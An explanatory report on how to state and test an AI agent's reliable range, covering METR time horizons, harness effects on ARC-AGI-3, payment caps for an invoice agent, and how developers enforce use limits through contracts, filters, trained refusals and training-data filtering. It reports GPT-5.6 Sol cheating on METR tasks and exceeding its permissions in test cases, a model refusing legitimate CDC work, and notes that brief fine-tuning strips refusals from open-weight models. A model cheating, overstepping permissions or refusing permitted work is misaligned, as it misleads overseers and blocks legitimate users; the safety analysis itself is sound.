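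Difficulty may not rise steadily even with task length, which looks like the most orderly part of an agent's reliable range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming a steady rise, and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

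Recent models have far longer horizons, which METR cannot measure as precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because the tests contain few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. Her colleague David Rein also called the measurement "extremely noisy," according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

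GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June 2026 because it cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The result depends on a decision about what to count, as it did with the doubtful tumours in the dioxin study. That decision is easy for the furniture maker, because an agent that marks unmatched invoices as matched to clear the queue has failed.

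On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

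The same models do worse where success is harder to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Handling invoices involves both kinds of work, since anyone can check a copied total, but deciding whether a supplier's excuse is plausible takes judgement.

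Horizons may be much shorter in everyday work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of model ability, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. But even if he overstated the gap by a factor of five, a model that managed eight-hour tasks in tests would manage only tasks of about an hour in everyday work.

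METR's time horizons are more reliable as a trend than as absolute values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take on METR's tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A reported horizon of 12 hours might really be about 5 hours or 28. METR's chart is therefore good evidence that next year's agents will handle longer tasks, but it gives little help in setting the limit for this year's agents.

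### One model in two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the agent needs compared with people, so a score of 70% does not mean the agent won 70% of the games. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, as the Brazilian site TecStudio reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to results Mowshowitz quotes from ARC Prize, the test's organiser.

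The two setups use different *harnesses*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it keeps between requests. Under the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

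ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives detailed results for the model that came before GPT-6.2 Astra. The tester can choose how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

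The model scored 34 points higher in the adapted harness with no reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. In the standard harness, switching from no reasoning to low reasoning halved the score, but in the adapted harness the reasoning setting hardly mattered. Someone who tested only "none" and "maximum" and assumed that the other settings would score between them would have been badly wrong about "low" in the standard harness and nearly right in the adapted one.

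OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the gap arises. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages instead of deleting them raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize, which does not, found a similar gap.

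ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the standard harness compares all models under the same conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The furniture maker cares how its agent performs in a different harness, which a software company wrote for accountants and which may delete old messages as the standard one did.

The reliable range therefore belongs to the whole system, meaning the model together with its harness, tools and settings. If a company changes how its agent stores old messages, it should clear the system again, even if the model is identical, as the US Navy does for a heavier camera pod. So a developer also cannot state the range for every customer. It can report results for a few named setups, and whoever assembles a different one has to test it.

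Even a perfect score in the right harness would be little evidence that an agent can handle invoices reliably, because suppliers behave less consistently than the test games do, and a few of them lie. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed, closed-ended rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### Limits on permissions and kinds of task

Another objection to stating a range in advance is that a model may behave differently when its situation resembles a test, so its measured failure rate may not hold in use.

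A company can limit what an agent is able to do without predicting everything it might do. The furniture maker's bank can reject any payment above €5,000 and any payment to an account that is not on an approved list, whatever the agent has read in an invoice. The cap reduces the loss L from a mistake and so raises the failure rate B/(B + L) that the company can tolerate. The bank or some other system outside the agent has to enforce the cap. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permission in almost half of OpenAI's test cases, so writing "do not pay more than €5,000" in the agent's instructions would have been weak protection with that model. An agent that cannot pay €9,000 at once might still make two payments of €4,500, so the company also needs a daily limit.

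The company can also restrict the kind of task the agent handles. It might let the agent process only typed invoices from suppliers with an order on file, and send everything else to a clerk. This gives the agent a nearly fixed function, like the landing aid in EASA's guidance, and makes a list of conditions feasible again. But the company loses much of the flexibility it paid for.

It can then update the limits with data from actual use. If clerks check 300 randomly chosen invoices a month and find no mistakes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% after the first month and 0.1% after the tenth, provided the system stays the same. The sample has to be random because clerks who check only the invoices the agent flagged as doubtful will miss the mistakes it didn't flag. Complaints are also biased, because suppliers are more likely to report being underpaid than overpaid.

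This reply works for invoices because they are numerous, similar and fairly easy to check. It works less well for an agent that plans a merger or investigates a fraud once a year. A company can still limit such an agent's permissions, but it will never collect 300 comparable cases, let alone 30,000. Nobody can yet state a reliable range in advance for such work. An accurate entry would list the few cases somebody has tried.

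### A record for an invoice agent

The furniture maker could keep a record like the one below, in which all the figures are invented. The wording follows the rule on "can" and "may" in NIST's draft standard. The percentages in brackets are 95% upper bounds.

| Claim | Conditions tested | Failures | Who may lift the limit | When the entry expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent can read the supplier, amount and due date on typed invoices, in batches of up to 200. | 6,000 invoices in English and German from 400 suppliers | 12, or 0.2% (0.32%) | The finance systems team, after testing other languages or larger batches | When the model, harness or PDF reader changes, or after 12 months |
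| 2. The agent cannot reliably read handwritten invoices. | 200 scanned invoices from 60 suppliers | 18, or 9% (13%) | The finance systems team, after a test with fewer than 1% failures | When the model, harness or scanner changes |
| 3. The agent can ignore instructions hidden in invoices, for five known kinds of attack. | 600 attacks, 120 of each kind | 0 (0.5%) | The security team, after testing other kinds | After three months, or when anyone finds a new kind of attack |
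| 4. *Hard to sort.* The agent may not release a payment above €5,000 without a person's approval. | 3,000 trial payments of all sizes | 0 (0.1%) | The finance director | At the yearly review, or when the model changes |
| 5. Nobody may use the agent to decide which suppliers to drop. | 300 past decisions, compared with those of experienced buyers | 10, or 3.3% (6%) | The board | Only when the board repeals it |

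At 2,000 typed invoices a month, the first entry implies about four mistakes a month and probably no more than six. The upper figure assumes that the mistakes were independent, so the team should also note how many suppliers they came from. If all twelve mistakes were on one template rather than spread across twelve, they are a fault that somebody can fix and not bad luck. The team should also record whether it counted refusals as failures, since a model may decline an invoice that it could have read.

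The first entry is like a demonstrated crosswind in that it records what has been tested. Nobody has tried the agent on batches of 300, so there is no evidence that it fails on them. The second is an ordinary capability limit, which will disappear when a better model passes the test. The bound in the third entry covers only the attacks the security team thought of, so it expires soon.

The fifth entry is a use limit. The agent agreed with experienced buyers in almost 97% of cases, so the company knows it would do the job fairly well. The board prohibits the use anyway because some of the suppliers are family firms that depend on the company, and the board wants a person to make that decision and explain it to them. The test result is still worth recording so that a future board reconsidering the rule will not have to guess how well the agent performs.

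The fourth entry is hard to sort because the finance director had two reasons for it. The first is the risk of error. At 100 large payments a month, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean one wrong payment about every ten months, and the director does not want to lose more than €5,000 at a time. Better test results would weaken this reason and might justify a cap of €20,000. The second reason is that the auditors want a second person to approve every large payment. That rule already applies to the company's clerks, however careful they are, and no test result for the agent would change it.

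The company could split the entry into a failure rate for payments and a rule about approval. That would settle who corrects which part, but the €5,000 cap would still depend on both reasons. When a new model makes half as many mistakes, the finance systems team will not know whether to ask for a higher cap unless the director has written down what the cap would be for an agent that made no mistakes.

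## What happens when a use limit is built into the model?

The furniture maker's board forbids using the invoice agent to choose which suppliers to drop, but the agent would still do so if a manager asked. A model's developer has stronger options than a written rule. It can block forbidden requests, train the model to refuse them, or leave material out of the training data so that the model never learns the job. A ban looks more like a capability limit to the user the deeper it is built into the model.

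Suppose a developer forbids people to use its model to write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. A hospital's security team asks the model for one to test whether an attacker could reach patient records. The result depends on how the developer enforces the ban.

### Contracts

If the ban exists only in the contract, the model is unchanged, so the team gets its exploit. The hospital has then broken its agreement, and the developer may never find out.

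Anthropic's two bans for the Pentagon rested on its usage policy, which Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Anthropic also cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. The public version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect and sometimes stop harmful activity as it happens, and the usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only some of this protection. Its monitoring gives each prompt a risk score, but the score cannot affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot read it.

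Press coverage during the dispute described the bans differently. On 27 February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted the two uses both in its contract and through safeguards built into the models. If the bans were only contractual, Anthropic could have lifted them that afternoon by signing the "all lawful uses" term, but if they were also built into the model, the Pentagon would have needed a new model, because Anthropic cannot update an installed one and has to train a replacement. The court's finding is the better evidence, since it rests on a sworn account that the government did not rebut.

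"Purely contractual" describes only the policy. Because of how Anthropic trained it, a Claude model can still decline a request that the contract permits. This is how one court could find the bans purely contractual while the D.C. Circuit pointed to refusals that government users had encountered. The D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover open restrictions.

### Licences

A model that anyone can download usually comes with a licence instead of a negotiated contract. The hospital runs the model on its own computers and gets the exploit it wanted, but it is often unclear whether the hospital has broken any binding rule.

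A usage policy can conflict with a permissive licence, as Alibaba's may for Qwen. Chae and colleagues add that Apache 2.0 sets out a complete list of conditions for passing a model on, so the licence often overrides a separate policy against exploits. The developer can't add the ban to the licence and still call it open source, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, does not accept licences that discriminate against a field of activity. Chae and colleagues surveyed 500 popular models and found that 307 had permissive licences.

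The policy may fail to bind the hospital even without this conflict. An open-source licence grants permission, so it works without anyone's agreement, but a policy that imposes duties normally needs the user to accept it in some way. US courts have generally been sceptical of linked terms that users had no good reason to notice. A policy that neither the model card nor the licence mentions is even less likely to bind users. Chae and colleagues also cite Klyman's 2024 concerns that developers' policies differ widely, that private companies write them on their own authority, and that they are hard to enforce unless the licence clearly includes them.

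Some developers, such as Meta, put the policy inside a custom licence. This removes the conflict, but Chae and colleagues cite a more basic problem that Henderson and Lemley raised in 2025. Copyright protects what a human author creates, and a model's weights come out of an automatic training process, so copyright may not cover them. The courts have not settled the question. If there is no copyright in the weights, the hospital does not need a licence to copy them, and the developer would have to show that the hospital had agreed to a contract. It could probably do so if it made everyone click "I agree" before downloading, but it would have more trouble if the hospital got its copy from somebody else.

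Open-weight developers also have few ways to discover a breach. They may therefore be unable to enforce a ban in a licence, and the model remains fully able to write exploits.

### Monitoring and filters

A company that runs the model on its own servers can check requests and answers. It typically uses a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories, and blocks anything in a forbidden category. The hospital's team sees an error message or a refusal, even though the model itself could have written the exploit. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about offensive hacking.

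A filter is still fairly easy to recognise as a rule because it is separate from the model. The developer can switch it off for one customer and leave it on for another, as Anthropic did when it released one underlying model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The developer could also switch it off for the hospital after checking that the security team really works there. Without such a check, the filter has little information to distinguish the team from a criminal, since their requests may be worded identically.

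### Trained refusals

To train a refusal, a developer typically shows the model many forbidden requests and rewards it for declining them. The hospital's team then gets "I can't help with that", even with no filter in place. The word "can't" is misleading, because the model usually keeps the ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares this training to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. It also reports that a short round of further training, several hundred steps or fewer, consistently undoes the existing protections on open-weight models.

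The strength of a trained refusal depends on who holds the model's weights. A customer who reaches the model through the developer's servers can only try rephrasing the request, while one who has downloaded it can train the refusal away in an afternoon. Somebody else may already have published a version without the refusal.

Refusals can also stop people the developer never meant to stop. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Questions about how a dangerous germ spreads are routine at the CDC but would look alarming from an anonymous account. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable in a way that suited the CDC's "mission and expertise". Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome or thought anyone had acted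 maliciously or even carelessly.

The government's lawyers mentioned the incident repeatedly in the Anthropic case. It is fair evidence that a built-in limit can interfere with legitimate work, but weak evidence of a threat to military operations, because the CDC had not been using the version made for government, and a supplier that wanted to obstruct its customer would be unlikely to have fixed the problem. In describing the incident, Judge Lin did not specify whether the refusals came from the model's training or from a filter. The cause made no difference to the CDC's scientists, but it determines how long a repair takes, since a developer can change a filter's settings in minutes, while retraining a model takes much longer.

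Comparing a model's answers across languages can sometimes show that it is declining and not failing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A model that discusses a subject in three languages and avoids it in a fourth does not lack the information. The result also shows that outsiders can measure a built-in policy choice that the developer has not documented, although a tester who worked only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

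### How refusals distort test scores

Suppose the hospital gives a model 100 exploit-writing tasks on a practice system. The model solves 60, tries and fails at 15, and declines 25. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 60%. Leaving them out gives 60 out of 75, or 80%, but this figure may also be wrong, because the refused tasks might be harder or easier than the rest. The share of tasks the model can solve is somewhere between 60%, if it would have failed all 25 it declined, and 85%, if it would have solved them all. Narrowing that range requires getting the model to attempt those tasks.

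The 60% figure is right for a hospital that will use the model exactly as sold. It would mislead a government that wants to know what a thief could do with the stolen weights, or a hospital whose developer had offered to remove the refusals. If the next version of the model declined only 5 of the 100 tasks and solved 75, a reader who saw only the scores would think it had become better at hacking, even though the increase might come only from fewer refusals.

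Refusals and errors also need to be counted separately on harmless tasks. To measure unwarranted refusal, a tester needs requests that the developer has no reason to refuse, such as a nurse's question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. If a model declines 8 of 400 such questions and answers 12 of them wrongly, a single failure rate of 5% combines two different problems. Reducing the wrong answers requires a better model or a reviewer, while the refusals may need only a change in the developer's settings. The refusals are also less dangerous, because the nurse knows she has no answer.

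Government testers remove the causes of refusals where they can. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with leading American models. The testers, who included Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), switched off the American models' system-level safeguards "to reduce refusals" and measure the most the models could do. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the cyberattacks in the tests.

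One test uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any program on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

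The institutes could fairly treat Kimi K3's low scores as a lack of skill. A test of the publicly sold versions might have ranked the models differently, because an American model whose filter blocked every request would have scored zero. The hospital's security team could then have got more help from the less capable model. Both rankings would be correct, but they would be useful to different readers, so UK AISI and CAISI state that the public American versions have safeguards enabled.

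### Leaving material out of training

The innermost method is to keep the model from learning the forbidden skill in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on knowledge related to biological weapons. They used harmless questions about virology and laboratory methods as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and built a filter with two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 biology documents on sensitive subjects. Any training document with fewer than two of the terms passed without further checks, which cleared about 92% of them.
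2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove. It had learned from about 198,000 examples of sensitive biology, ordinary biology and general text.

The stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the list had caught, about 8.4% of the main training set. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

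On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

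The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. The researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of sensitive biology text, over 10,000 steps, and the models stayed well behind the unfiltered one. Protections that other researchers had added after training usually failed far sooner. Circuit breaking, the main rival method, scrambles a model's internal processing of forbidden subjects, and even further training on harmless Wikipedia text undid it. The training on biology text took only about 17 hours on two powerful chips, so a determined group with more money and text might get further.

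When O'Brien and colleagues gave models a passage containing the answer, the models trained on filtered data used it about as well as those trained on unfiltered data. An agent that can search the web could therefore find much of what its developer left out. The researchers point out that a person could run the same search, so the model adds less in such cases. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passages, but no combination of defences held up when models were both trained further and given passages.

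A developer that keeps its weights private could make use of this gap. It could train a model without the sensitive material and give trusted users, such as the CDC, a database of the missing facts. The model could then help a virologist with tasks it would be unable to do for a stranger. The developer would decide who got the database, so a use limit would determine who got past the capability limit.

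Moonshot applied the same idea to hacking in a far larger model. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking material both from the training text and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general coding. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models have to exploit real software flaws:

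| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solves about four in five, so it can still hack. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On these figures, the cuts kept Kimi K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have passed.

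The filter probably did less here than in *Deep Ignorance* because hacking is mostly a skill. A model that was never trained on text about a particular virus cannot work out its properties, but one that understands how programs work can often find ways to break them. To reduce the model's hacking ability further, Moonshot would have had to remove much of the general coding material, which would have ruined the product. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

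Filtering also affects every user alike. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The hospital's team does this kind of work, but it gets the weaker model too. A contract or a filter on the developer's servers could have made an exception for it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an odd case under the four questions from the first section. The hospital breaks no rule by asking for an exploit, and anyone with the right data and enough computing power is allowed to try to restore the missing skill, so for the hospital this is an ordinary capability limit. Capability limits normally disappear when the model improves, but this one may not, because Moonshot can make the same cuts next time. The choice may not be Moonshot's alone. A week before the release, China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating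 malware and on tools that search for software flaws. A customer who knew only the 81% figure might wait for a better version that Moonshot does not intend to make.

One company's use limit might accidentally become another company's capability limit. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking, since Anthropic's filters would have kept most answers about advanced attacks out of the training material. This is a guess, and there are other possible explanations, such as Moonshot having spent little effort on hacking. If the guess is right, Moonshot may not have known that Anthropic's filters had limited what its model could do.

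### The objection to preferences "baked into" a model

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, objected to built-in limits in general. In a television interview quoted in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, he complained of "a different policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution". The constitution is Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. He argued that such preferences could spread through the supply chain and leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour.

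Michael also had a more practical worry. He told Fortune (7 March 2026) that he had asked himself what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight. A soldier who relies on a model needs to know beforehand whether it will answer. A contractual ban has no effect on the model in the middle of a battle, so it can't cause this problem. The two bans that Anthropic refused to drop were contractual, so removing them would not have addressed Michael's worry.

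The commentator Marcus replies that OpenAI also builds guardrails into its models, though differently, and that a model without any would be uncontrollable, so anyone who objects to guardrails as such should stop using language models. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) also notes that all the leading models, including Elon Musk's Grok, come with instructions that guide their values and behaviour. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic is a special danger, but it doesn't resolve Michael's worry, because a refusal in battle is just as harmful if every supplier's model might produce one. Marcus himself thinks it is dangerous to put models that make things up into weapons, whoever built them.

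If every model contains such choices, changing supplier only exchanges one set for another, and a buyer needs to know what they are. Developers have disclosed little about the deepest of these choices, the filtering of training data. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues listed several leading companies that had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content. None had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the effect. Moonshot's comparison of the same model with and without the filtering is a clear improvement on those disclosures.

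A developer can disclose only the effects it knows about. Anthropic, for example, presumably did not set out to obstruct a public health agency. Buyers therefore also have to test for refusals. If the Pentagon gave a model 3,000 realistic military requests and the model declined none, its refusal rate for such requests would probably be below 0.1%.

A model that answers but does worse work on subjects its developer dislikes is harder to detect than one that refuses. The Pentagon could request many pairs of similarly difficult plans, one to supply a field hospital and one to supply an artillery unit, and have officers grade them without knowing which model wrote them. A consistent gap in the grades would need an explanation, which might only be that the training text contained more about hospitals. In the California case, the government did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's technology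 had found anything malicious.

### Unable, trained to decline, or forbidden

A document that covers exploits should let the hospital tell which of these situations it is in. The entries below describe three possible models, with invented results for a test of 100 tasks.

| Status | What the developer writes | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Unable | The model cannot reliably write exploits. With refusals removed, it solved 4 tasks. | Further training, or a better model |
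| Trained to decline | The model declines requests for exploits. It declined 97 tasks as sold, and solved 70 with refusals removed. | The developer's consent or, for open weights, further training by anyone |
| Forbidden but able | Customers may not use the model to write exploits. It declined no tasks and solved 70. | New terms from the developer |

The hospital should look for a different tool if it reads the first entry, ask the developer for a version without the refusals if it reads the second, as the CDC in effect did, and seek a change to the contract if it reads the third. The contract change doesn't require an engineer. If the developer wrote only "not for offensive security work", the hospital could waste months on the wrong remedy.

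A document for a real model may need more than one entry. Anthropic both forbids some uses and trains Claude to decline related requests, but the forbidden uses and the declined requests may not match exactly. If a filter declines the requests, the entry has to name the product, because another product built on the same model may have a different filter or none. For a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, the developer should also state that it reduced the skill on purpose, by how much, and whether it plans to do so again.

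Developers have one good reason to hesitate over the second entry, which is that criminals can learn from the figure of 70 that the refusals are worth attacking. A developer could give the exact number only to governments and to customers it has checked, and tell everyone else that the model declines these tasks and would otherwise do many of them well. Criminals would still learn something from this, but they can find out much of it by trying, and the hospital cannot plan around a limit if the developer conceals what kind of limit it is.
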